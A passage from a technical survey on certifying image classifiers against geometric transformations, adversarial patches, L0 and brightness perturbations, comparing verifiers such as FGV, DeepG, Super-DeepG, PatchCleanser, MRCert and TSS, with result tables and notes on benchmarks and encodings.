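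Scaling the toy stroke by up to 2% in either direction shows that the boxes are loose. The source of the top middle pixel lies between 0.98 and 1.02 pixels above the centre. FGV gives the top pixel a weight between 0.98 and 1 and the centre pixel a weight between 0 and 0.02, so the new value lies between 0.882 and 0.916. The true maximum is 0.9, because an average of 0.9 and 0.8 cannot exceed 0.9. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent, although one must fall as the other rises.

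FGV is fast enough to run during training, which Yang and colleagues call Certified Geometric Training (CGT). Checking every piece of the range for every training image would take too long. CGT therefore picks a random parameter value θ and uses the loss

κ · loss(scores at θ) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores on [θ − ν, θ + ν]).

The first term rewards accuracy on the transformed image, and the second rewards a successful proof on the small interval around it. Training begins with κ = 1 and ν = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the interval. Because θ changes from batch to batch, the network eventually becomes provable across the whole range.

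The next table compares CGT and FGV with the earlier approach, which uses adversarial training and transformed training images, then verifies with DeepG. The DeepG results come from 100 images and the FGV results from 10,000.

| Dataset and transformation | Earlier approach: clean | Earlier approach: certified | CGT and FGV: clean | CGT and FGV: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
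| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels | 99.1% | 77.0% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 34.0% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing | 68.5% | 39.0% | 70.1% | 51.0% |

On the 100 images used for DeepG, the CGT network's certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 rotations was also 65%, so the new approach improved clean accuracy there without losing certified accuracy. The improvement on combined transformations is far larger, since a slow verifier can't feasibly split over four or five parameters. FGV took 0.00045 seconds per image for the MNIST rotations and DeepG took 19 seconds, although FGV's time is an average over a batch of 10,000 images that share the same weights.

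CGT also works for networks that output a number instead of a label. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a steering angle from a road photograph and bounded its output for rotations of up to 2°. With ordinary training, the interval bounds allowed any angle from −90° to 90°. With CGT, the guaranteed range was 5.4° wide on average, and the mean error on unrotated photographs was 5.36°, compared with 6.07° for ordinary training.

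### Two lines instead of one

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, made the enclosure tighter than DeepG's. A pixel may brighten and then darken as the angle changes, and one straight line cannot follow it closely. They therefore require the pixel's value to lie above several lower lines and below several upper lines. Their experiments use two lines on each side. They fit each line to the samples in one half of the range but require it to bound every sample, then correct the bounds with a Lipschitz constant, as DeepG does.

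The tighter bounds help only if the network verifier accepts them, so Batten and colleagues use Venus, a complete MILP-based verifier. They prefer to make one precise call on a wide range rather than many calls on small intervals, because each call to such a verifier can take a long time.

With one line per side, Venus verified 20% of 50 images on a small convolutional MNIST network, for rotations of up to 10° with a 30-minute limit and no splitting. With two lines per side, it verified 48%. In one translation test, the share rose from zero to 32%. The second line made little difference on a two-layer network, where the ranges were so small that the pixel curves were almost straight.

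The paper also reports the share of images that were "falsified", but a high share does not show that the network makes mistakes on transformed images. On the two-layer network with shearing, single lines gave 20% verified and 80% falsified, while pairs gave 26% verified and 74% falsified. Unless the two runs used different images, at least three images had a "counterexample" with single lines and a proof of robustness with pairs. Those counterexamples must lie in the gap between the enclosure and the true set, so they are not sheared versions of the original image.

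Batten and colleagues also ran two of DeepG's tests, with splitting. On MNIST rotations, DeepG had verified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while Venus verified 90.8% with single lines and 92.9% with pairs. On CIFAR-10 with rotation and shearing, DeepG had verified 54.2%, while Venus verified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with pairs. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain there comes from the stronger network verifier rather than the extra lines.

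### Super-DeepG

In April 2026, researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG for GPUs (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026, *Certified geometric robustness*). They want to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands, but so far the tool handles only classification.

Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's three steps but removes the parts that run poorly on a GPU, such as the linear programming solver that DeepG calls for every pixel. Cohen and colleagues note that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise we could raise it. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact and computes the best slope with a formula. In DeepG's example, if the line touches the sample at 0.1, the slopes to the other four samples are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line must stay below those samples, so it takes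 the lowest slope, −0.9, which gives 1.07 − 0.90φ.

The other change is in the correction step. Instead of repeatedly dividing the worst interval, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal pieces and evaluates all of them at once. Making each piece's uncertainty at most ε requires

N ≥ L · (θ_max − θ_min) / (2ε).

For an interval of 1° on MNIST with a tolerance of 0.001, N is about 250.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two tools on DeepG's networks, with 100 images per test:

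| Dataset and range | Interval size | Clean accuracy | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% in 210.72 s | 98% in 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% in 48.38 s | 86% in 1.14 s |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% in 460.93 s | 98% in 1.34 s |
| MNIST, scaling ±2% | 4% | 100% | 98% in 4.25 s | 99% in 0.16 s |
| MNIST, shearing ±2% | 4% | 100% | 98% in 4.30 s | 100% in 0.16 s |
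| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% in 2,389.70 s | 65% in 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 79% | 69% in 248.13 s | 75% in 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 72% | 69% in 278.29 s | 69% in 0.71 s |

The percentages are certified accuracies and the times are per image. The largest speed-up is about 526 times, but DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a GPU, so some of the speed-up may come from the hardware rather than the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues also report slower DeepG times than the original paper, and attribute the difference to their set-up. Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on the same CIFAR-10 rotations, also with 65% certified, though their settings may have differed. Super-DeepG would be about 10 times faster than that, compared with 315 times faster than the DeepG time Cohen and colleagues report.

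In the two MNIST rotation rows, both tools verify 86 images with intervals of 6° and all 98 correctly classified images with intervals of 1°, so the enclosure no longer reduces certified accuracy at 1°. Super-DeepG took longer at 6° than at 1° because it used 1,000 samples and 14,500 pieces per interval instead of 10 samples and about 250 pieces. With 10 samples, the 6° run took 0.13 seconds and still verified 86 images.

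Narrow intervals also beat the extra lines of Batten and colleagues. With 6° intervals, their method proves 91 of the 98 images in 28.3 seconds each, which is more than Super-DeepG's 86. But it proves fewer than Super-DeepG does with 1° intervals in 0.40 seconds. Batten and colleagues were right that splitting is expensive with a slow network verifier. Super-DeepG uses CROWN, which is fast enough to make splitting the better choice. (Their paper describes the MNIST test as ten intervals of 3°, which would cover only half of the range from −30° to 30°. Cohen and colleagues take the interval size to be 6°.)

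### Super-DeepG compared with FGV

Super-DeepG's performance relative to FGV depends on the network. On networks trained with CGT, Cohen and colleagues adjusted the interval sizes until both tools certified about the same share of images. For MNIST rotations, both certified about 94%, and FGV took 0.002 seconds per image while Super-DeepG took 0.17. For CIFAR-10 rotations, both certified 63% in about one second, with FGV using intervals of 0.0002° and Super-DeepG using intervals of 0.0125°.

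On networks without such training, FGV does much worse. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.90 seconds per image with 1° intervals. FGV's results were as follows:

| FGV interval size | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 s |
| 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 s |
| 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |

Loose interval bounds explain why FGV starts low, but not why it stalls at 23%. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds approach the true scores as the interval shrinks, so FGV should eventually verify the same images as Super-DeepG if both tools encode the same rotations. Rounding errors may cause the stall at the smallest interval size, about 0.00000003 radians. But FGV also stalls on MNIST, at 70% compared with Super-DeepG's 98%, and the intervals there are more than a hundred times wider. The two tools may therefore encode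 the rotation or the network differently. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss the cause, so the 23% is better evidence of how FGV performed in these runs than of the limits of interval bounds.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The network came from the 2024 verification competition and had no geometric training. Its clean accuracy on the 100 test images was 59%. The table gives the best result for each tool before FGV ran out of memory or stopped improving.

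| Transformation | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±5° | 10% in about 10 s | 18% in 3.73 s |
| Scaling ±2% | 35% in 12.96 s | 36% in 4.34 s |
| Shearing ±2% | 47% in 8.96 s | 48% in 3.16 s |

Super-DeepG has a clear lead in certified accuracy only for rotation. For scaling and shearing, the tools differ by one image, and Super-DeepG's advantage is speed. Even for rotation, it fails to certify 41 of the 59 correctly classified images, and the paper does not report an attack that would show how many of those are robust.

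All of these tools give deterministic guarantees, whereas randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly transformed copies of an image and returns the most common class, gives probabilistic ones.

### Letting each pixel move separately

Rotation, translation, scaling and shearing move pixels according to one formula for the whole image. A vector-field deformation instead gives each pixel its own small displacement, so it can also represent distortion from an uneven lens or a shaky hand. Its size parameter is the largest distance a pixel may move.

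If the displacements are independent, the perturbation set is a box, because the value of each new pixel depends only on its own displacement. Any box verifier can handle it without splitting. But the set is much larger than a set of shifts. When every pixel of the toy stroke can move left or right by up to half a pixel, the worst attack moves dark values into the middle column and bright values into both side columns. The margin falls to 0.5, compared with 1.15 when the whole image shifts right by half a pixel.

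Many images in the box look torn because neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions. A specification can exclude these images by requiring neighbouring displacements to be similar. The pixel values are then no longer independent, and a verifier that still uses the box may fail to prove a specification that is true.

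## Classifiers built to be certified against one perturbation class

The verifiers described so far take a finished network and try to bound its scores. An alternative is to build a classifier whose prediction rule makes robustness easy to prove. Usually the classifier runs an ordinary network, called the base network, on many partly hidden or altered copies of the image and returns the label with the most votes. A perturbation that can affect only a few votes cannot overturn a large enough lead.

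The proof depends only on the vote counts, so the base network can be far larger than a verifier could handle. But the guarantee covers the whole voting procedure, not the base network alone, which may be as easy to fool as before. Every guaranteed prediction therefore requires a vote, which on a CIFAR-10 image can take anywhere from one pass through a specially designed network to 100,000 passes through an ordinary one.

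The guarantee is deterministic if the classifier evaluates every copy the rule allows. If there are too many copies and it samples them instead, the guarantee is probabilistic and holds with a stated confidence.

### Randomized ablation for L0 perturbations

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) describe randomized ablation, a classifier they had proposed earlier for certification against L0 perturbations. It keeps k random pixels of the image, hides the rest and classifies the remaining pixels with a base network. Hidden pixels get a code that no real colour has, so the network can distinguish them from black pixels. The final prediction is the label that the base network returns most often over all choices of k pixels.

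Suppose an attacker changes t of the N pixels. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of the C(N, k) ways to choose the retained pixels, C(N − t, k) avoid every changed pixel. The chance that a random choice includes at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(N − t, k) / C(N, k).

When the choice misses all the changed pixels, the base network receives the same input as before the attack and returns the same label. The attack can therefore change at most a share Δ of the votes. If the correct label has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes on the original image, it keeps more than half of them after any attack. If we also know the other labels' shares, a lead of more than 2Δ over each of them is enough for the correct label to stay ahead, because the attack can at worst move a share Δ of the votes from the correct label to one other label.

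On MNIST, randomized ablation reaches its largest median radius with k = 45, where the base network receives 45 of the 784 pixels. For t = 5, this gives Δ ≈ 0.256, so the correct label needs about 76% of the votes. For t = 11, it needs 98%. At t = 12, Δ exceeds 0.5 and no image can be certified. A smaller k would allow a larger t, but the base network would have to classify from even fewer pixels.

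There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of 784 pixels, so the vote shares have to be estimated from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random choices to pick the likely winner and 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its share at 95% confidence. If the true share is too low to certify, the chance that the sample still produces a certificate is at most 5%. The certificate applies to the label that would win the full vote, which a deployed classifier also has to estimate from a sample.

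### Derandomized smoothing for patches

A 5×5 patch is also an L0 perturbation of 25 pixels, so randomized ablation can certify robustness to it. But the scattered pixels that randomized ablation keeps include part of the patch too often. On an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a randomly placed 2×2 block does so 25% of the time.

Levine and Feizi therefore keep pixels that are next to each other. Their column smoothing shows the base network a band of s adjacent columns and hides everything else. An image that is w pixels wide has w such bands, counting those that leave on one side and re-enter on the other. An n×n patch overlaps n + s − 1 of them, so no patch can change the winner if its lead over every rival is at least

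2(n + s − 1),

plus one vote if the rival would win a tie. With a 5×5 patch and four-column bands on CIFAR-10, the patch touches 8 of the 32 bands, so a lead of 17 votes is always enough. Block smoothing works the same way with s × s squares, of which the patch overlaps (n + s − 1)². Because 32 bands or 1,024 blocks are few enough to try them all, the method is called derandomized smoothing and its guarantee is deterministic.

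Levine and Feizi compared the L0 certificate with the patch certificate for the same 5×5 patch. Their intermediate versions show where the improvement comes from. The table gives certified accuracy at the best setting for each version:

| Certificate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, for any 25 pixels | 7.6% | 13.3% |
| Column smoothing with sampled bands | 16.3% | 50.4% |
| Column smoothing with all bands | 22.2% | 57.4% |
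| The same, with abstention | 53.2% | 58.1% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from using bands instead of scattered pixels. The best L0 result uses k = 25, for which Δ is about 0.47, so the correct label needs 97% of the votes. On MNIST, abstention matters most. Many bands of a digit are entirely black, and a network that must output a label gives these bands an arbitrary one. With abstention, the network votes for every label whose score passes a threshold, and for none if no score does. The L0 certificate is stronger than the others because the 25 altered pixels may lie anywhere.

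On the CIFAR-10 test set, column smoothing reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the interval-trained networks of Chiang and colleagues. On MNIST, its certified accuracy was 52.4%, below the interval-trained networks' 60.4%. Column smoothing also certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image.

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) points out that column smoothing has a serious weakness to wide, short patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has about as many pixels as a 5×5 square, but it touches 27 of the 32 four-column bands. Certification would require a lead of 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 bands. Metzen and Yatsura found that certified accuracy falls close to zero for this shape and for 12×2 patches. They argue that an attacker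 has no reason to prefer squares, so they don't regard column smoothing as a general defence against patches.

### Getting all the votes from one pass

Block smoothing handles wide patches better but needs a separate pass for each block. Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert gets all its votes in a single pass. It is a convolutional network in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters, so each output depends only on a small window of the image (its receptive field), for example 7×7 pixels. Each output gives every label a vote of 0 or 1, and BagCert adds up the votes for each label.

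BagCert also uses a tighter count than Levine and Feizi's rule, which assumes that all the votes a patch can reach currently favour the correct label and could switch to one rival. BagCert instead checks the actual votes for each patch position. In one of the paper's examples, the correct label leads by 5 and the patch can reach 3 votes. The older rule cannot certify the image because it requires a lead of more than 6. BagCert can, because the correct label leads by 4 among the votes the patch cannot reach, so it still wins by 1 if the other three all go to the rival.

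This tighter count raised certified accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. With a 7×7 receptive field, BagCert reached 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 5×5 patches. Running certification on all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing. For rectangular patches of 24 pixels, BagCert certified at least 40% of images whatever the patch's shape.

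Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, also used small receptive fields, after examining why patches work so well on ordinary networks. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, each local feature in the last layer depends on a 483×483-pixel area, so even a small patch falls inside most receptive fields. On ImageNet, patches covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, but made the final label wrong 99.9% of the time. Xiang and colleagues attributed the difference between local and final error rates to a few extremely large feature values, which dominate when the network averages its features.

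BagCert prevents this by limiting each vote to 0 or 1. PatchGuard instead finds a region of abnormally large features and masks it before adding up the rest. It therefore masks large values created by an attacker, while small ones have little influence on the result.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A network that uses only small pieces of an image can't be very accurate. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) hides only a small part of the image and works with any base network. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes PatchCleanser's algorithm and the condition for a certificate.

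PatchCleanser uses a set of masks such that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. In the first round, it applies each mask in turn and classifies the masked image with the base network. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn on top of the first. If the second-round labels for one of these images all agree, PatchCleanser returns their label. If none of these images has unanimous second-round labels, it returns the majority label from the first round.

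An image passes the certification test if the base network gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that covers the patch. The patched image and the original are identical once M is applied to both.

- In the first round, M therefore gives the correct label, so a unanimous first round is correct.
- In the second round, a wrong label cannot be unanimous, because one of the added masks is M and that pair gives the correct label.
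- If the first-round majority is wrong, the image under M is among those that go to the second round. All its second-round labels are correct, so PatchCleanser returns the correct label before it can fall back on the majority.

The number of passes grows with the square of the number of masks. With 36 masks, for example, certification requires 666 different masked images. A prediction needs only 36 passes when the first round is unanimous.

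### Recovery and detection

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two guarantees, both of which papers report as certified accuracy. Certified recovery means the classifier returns the correct label for every patched version of the image. Certified detection means only that it issues a warning whenever a patch has changed the label.

Detection requires only one round of masking. Suppose the base network gives the original image the same label under each mask as it does without a mask. If a patch then changes the label, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, and the disagreement triggers a warning. But the user still does not know the correct label, and an attacker may be able to trigger warnings with patches that do not change the label.

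CrossCert addresses this by comparing the results of two recovery classifiers. For some images, it can guarantee that no patch will change the correct label or trigger a warning. Zhou and colleagues call this guarantee unwavering certification and achieved it for up to 44.7% of ImageNet images and 78.8% of CIFAR-10 images.

Certified detection is an easier goal than certified recovery, so its percentages tend to be higher and do not belong in the same ranking. For ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection for 70.1% of images with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet. Earlier detectors reached 64.9% and 55.9%.

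### Recent results for patches

Much of the progress since 2020 comes from better base networks, especially vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small squares and so can easily leave out the hidden parts. The next table gives certified recovery for patches covering about 2% of an ImageNet image. The CIFAR-10 patches cover 2.4%, except for PatchCURE and MRCert, where they cover 2%. The results for PatchGuard and PatchCleanser come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and those for ViP, PatchCURE and MRCert come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

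| Classifier | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: certified | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing (2020) | 44.6% | 13.9% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| ViP, transformer with voting (2022) | 70.8% | 41.4% | – | – |
| PatchCleanser with a transformer (2022) | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| PatchCURE, a faster successor (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% | 98.2% | 80.9% |
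| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 97.6% | 67.4% |

With a ResNet instead of a transformer, PatchCleanser certifies 53.0% on ImageNet, so the transformer alone adds nine points. Lyu and colleagues also cite 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, which changes how the base network is trained. The CIFAR-10 results in the last three rows are for images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. If the patch is on the enlarged image, these results do not strictly cover a patch on the original, because enlarging the image would blur the patch into surrounding pixels.

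Lyu and colleagues claim much higher certified accuracy for CertMask, 75.5% on ImageNet and 96.4% on CIFAR-10. CertMask uses only one round of masking, with enough overlapping masks to cover every patch k times. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

The paper proves that the masks cover every patch k times, but not that the vote then gives the correct label. Suppose k = 6 and a patch changes the label to the same wrong one in exactly six of the masked images where it is still visible. That label then has six votes, and CertMask returns it even if every other vote is correct. The proofs don't rule this out. CrossCert's analysis shows that agreement under single masks is enough for detection, so the 75.5% should not count as certified recovery without a further proof. The saving in computation is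 also doubtful. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in this test, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks, more than the 666 images in the PatchCleanser example.

### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean test images, but an image sent to a deployed classifier may already have a patch. If the clean version would have passed PatchCleanser's test, the classifier still returns the correct label, but running the test on the patched image can't confirm this. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) proves that if the patch makes the base network misclassify the image, the test always fails, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label and breaks the agreement the test requires.

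MRCert uses up to four masks to get around this. If the image seems to have a patch, MRCert searches for one mask under which the label stays the same wherever three more masks are placed. If it finds one, it certifies the label. If the base network labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert is guaranteed to certify every patched version of that image. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images meet this condition for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% do for 32-pixel patches.

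Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the patched images that fooled the base network, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. MRCert's guarantee holds only if the image has at most one patch, and it covers only the label that the classifier would give the clean image, which may be wrong. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image. BagCert took about seven minutes for the same number of images, but its certified accuracy was much lower.

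### Smoothing over brightness shifts and rotations

Geometric and brightness changes affect the whole image, so hiding pixels does not help against them. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) instead randomises the transformation.

For brightness, the classifier adds a random shift to all pixels, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label over many draws. If an attacker has already shifted the image by b, the total shift has mean b instead of 0. This changes the distribution only slightly when b is small. If the correct label has a share p of the votes, with p above 0.5, it keeps its majority as long as

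|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the classifier is robust to shifts of up to 0.128. The argument relies on two shifts in a row being equal to one larger shift. This fails if a camera clips the pixel values after the first shift.

Rotation has a similar problem, because rotating an image twice, with interpolation each time, does not give the same image as rotating it once by the total angle. TSS therefore rotates the image by many closely spaced angles and uses smoothing with random pixel noise to certify each rotated image against small pixel changes. It also computes how much the image can change between neighbouring angles. If the certified radius is always larger than this change, the proof covers the whole range of angles. The guarantee is probabilistic because the smoothed classifier's predictions are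 estimated from a sample of noisy images.

On ImageNet, TSS reached 30.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. Super-DeepG reached 18% on TinyImageNet for rotations of only up to 5°, but its guarantee applies to a single pass through an ordinary network, whereas TSS certifies a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

CC-Cert, which Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with an ordinary network. It estimates an upper bound on the probability that a random transformation changes the predicted label. The user chooses the distribution of the transformation's parameters, such as a uniform distribution over angles between −30° and 30°.

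Let Z be the largest change in any label's predicted probability when the image is transformed, and let d be half the gap between the two most probable labels. The label can change only if Z is at least d. The Chernoff bound gives

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(λZ)] / exp(λd)

for every positive λ. CC-Cert estimates the average on the right from random transformations and picks the λ that gives the lowest bound.

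CC-Cert's bound is weaker than the specifications in the earlier sections, which allow no exceptions. With TSS, the confidence level describes the risk that sampling produced a false certificate, and a true certificate covers every angle in the range. CC-Cert's bound allows some angles to fail even when it is correct. If the bound is 0.0001 for angles between −30° and 30°, the network may still fail on angles that together span 0.006°. This may be acceptable when the angle is random, as with a shaking camera, but an attacker who can choose the angle could pick one that fails.

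## Choosing datasets, networks and settings, and checking the encoding

Certified accuracy depends on the test images, the network, the perturbation size and the time limit, as well as on the verifier or the voting rule. It also depends on the encoding, which translates the specification into a form that a program can read. If the encoding is wrong, a sound verifier can give a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one.

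### Datasets

Researchers mostly use six image collections for these perturbation classes:

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Labels | Perturbations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 10 | all four classes |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 28×28, grey | 10 | L0 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 10 | all four classes |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | varies, colour | 43 | patches |
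| TinyImageNet | everyday photographs | 64×64, colour | 200 | geometric |
| ImageNet | everyday photographs | usually 224×224, colour | 1,000 | patches, rotation, brightness shifts |

A network's input may be smaller than the dataset's images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 9,408 inputs (56×56×3) for the competition's TinyImageNet network, but a full image has 12,288 values (64×64×3), so it must first be cropped or shrunk. The specification must state whether a rotation comes before or after this step, because rotating a cropped image leaves empty corners that real image content could partly fill if the rotation came first.

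The competition's three GTSRB networks take images of 30×30, 48×48 and 64×64 pixels. A 5×5 patch covers 2.8% of the smallest and 0.6% of the largest.

For aircraft landing, Cohen and colleagues intend to use LARD, a collection of runway images. Finding a runway is object detection, in which the network returns the position of a rectangle, so a positive margin is no longer sufficient. One alternative, used in the competition's yolo benchmark, is to require that at least one predicted rectangle keep the right object with a confidence above a threshold. Super-DeepG's published results do not use LARD images.

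### Typical sizes

The next table gives sizes that recur in published tests.

| Perturbation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Larger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening, δ | 0.001 to 0.085 | 0.001 to 0.085 | – |
| Uniform brightness shift | – | – | ±100 of 255 levels (ImageNet) |
| Bias field, ε | – | 0.06 | – |
| Patch | 2×2 and 5×5 | 2×2 and 5×5 | about 2% of the image (ImageNet) |
| L0, changed pixels | 3 to 6 | 3 | – |
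| Rotation | ±30° | ±10° | ±5° (TinyImageNet) |
| Translation | ±1 or ±2 pixels | – | – |
| Scaling | ±2% | ±1% | ±2% (TinyImageNet) |
| Shearing | ±2% | ±2% | ±2% (TinyImageNet) |

A perturbation size in pixels should not be reused across datasets with different image sizes. A shift of one pixel is 3.6% of the width of an MNIST image but 0.4% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. A square patch covering 2% of that photograph's area is 32 pixels wide, which is wider than an entire MNIST image.

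### Networks

Many of the networks come from two public sources, the repository of ERAN (a verifier from ETH Zurich) and the VNN-COMP benchmarks. ERAN's file names describe the networks. For instance, ffnnRELU-PGDK-w-0.1-6-500 is a fully connected ReLU network with six layers of 500 neurons. It was trained using PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

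An architecture alone does not identify a network. Cohen and colleagues tested two sets of networks with the same layers but different weights, and three of the networks in the FocusBranch experiments are retrained versions of competition networks.

Most of these networks are small. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses three MNIST networks from the competition with about 500 to 1,500 ReLUs, and three CIFAR-10 networks with about 3,200 to 6,800. Twelve of the 13 networks that Deng and colleagues tested have fewer than 5,000 neurons. The geometric tests use somewhat larger networks. The layer sizes that Cohen and colleagues list give about 9,600 ReLUs for MNIST and 45,200 for CIFAR-10. VNN-COMP includes VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, in only 18 of its 3,618 instances.

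It is worth checking how hard a benchmark is before choosing it. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes CROWN bounds without branching. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Nearly half of the instances are therefore of little use for measuring the value of a more advanced method.

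### Competition benchmarks beyond the L-infinity ball

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that networks and specifications grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022. Even so, most of the image benchmarks still use L-infinity balls. None of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses brightening, a patch of unknown position or an L0 ball. A few benchmarks come closer to these classes than the rest:

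| Benchmark | Perturbation | Values that can vary | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| metaroom | small camera movements | up to 5,376 | one box, computed in advance |
| dist_shift | sheared digits | probably 8 | image generator in front of the classifier |
| cifar_biasfield | smooth lighting changes | 16 | linear layer in front of the classifier |
| vggnet16 | selected pixel values | 1 to 150,528 | one box |
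| cctsdb_yolo | no description in the 2026 report | 2 | unclear |

The metaroom benchmark concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves by about 0.00001 metres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. A dense cloud of 3D points was projected into images for such movements, and the lowest and highest value of each pixel were recorded. The verifier receives only the box formed by these pixel ranges. Like a box around a rotation, it includes many images that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may not be a real view. If the recorded bounds come from a finite sample of positions, the box could also miss some real views.

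The dist_shift benchmark places a generative network in front of an MNIST classifier. The generator takes a digit and a short code for the distortion, and produces a sheared version of the digit. The combined network has 792 inputs, 784 for the fixed image and eight for the code. A proof covers every image that the generator produces for codes within a given range. The accuracy of these shears depends on how well the generator learned, which would not be a concern if they were computed with the formula for shearing.

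In 2026, the cifar_biasfield benchmark was used only as input to relusplitter, a benchmark that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

The smallest specifications in vggnet16 change a single pixel, which the benchmark's creator picked at random in advance. They therefore differ from L0 specifications with t = 1, which let the attacker choose any of the 50,176 pixels.

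Ladner and colleagues do not explain what the two free inputs of cctsdb_yolo represent, but two would be enough to give the position of a patch.

### How to encode each class

The nine-pixel stroke shows what a verifier needs for each class:

| Specification for the stroke | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Brightening, δ = 0.15 | one box, in which the top and bottom stroke pixels range over [0.9, 1] |
| Any 2×2 patch | four boxes, each with four pixels ranging over [0, 1] |
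| L0, t = 2 | the top-t bound, or a decomposition into 12 blocks |
| Right shift of up to 0.82 pixels | an added first layer whose only input is s, in [0, 0.82] |

The competition's file format, VNN-LIB, can express patch and L0 perturbations directly. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a file may join several boxes with "or", so a single file can hold a patch specification. For 5×5 patches on MNIST, the file would list 576 boxes, and the verifier may still have to examine them one at a time.

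For L0, the list of boxes soon becomes too long, so the bound or the decomposition has to be part of the verifier.

For the shift, an ordinary layer with one input and nine outputs can compute all the new pixel values. The centre pixel, for example, becomes 0.8 − 0.7s. Rotation involves sines, cosines and products, so it needs a special layer. Super-DeepG supplies one for the auto_LiRPA library.

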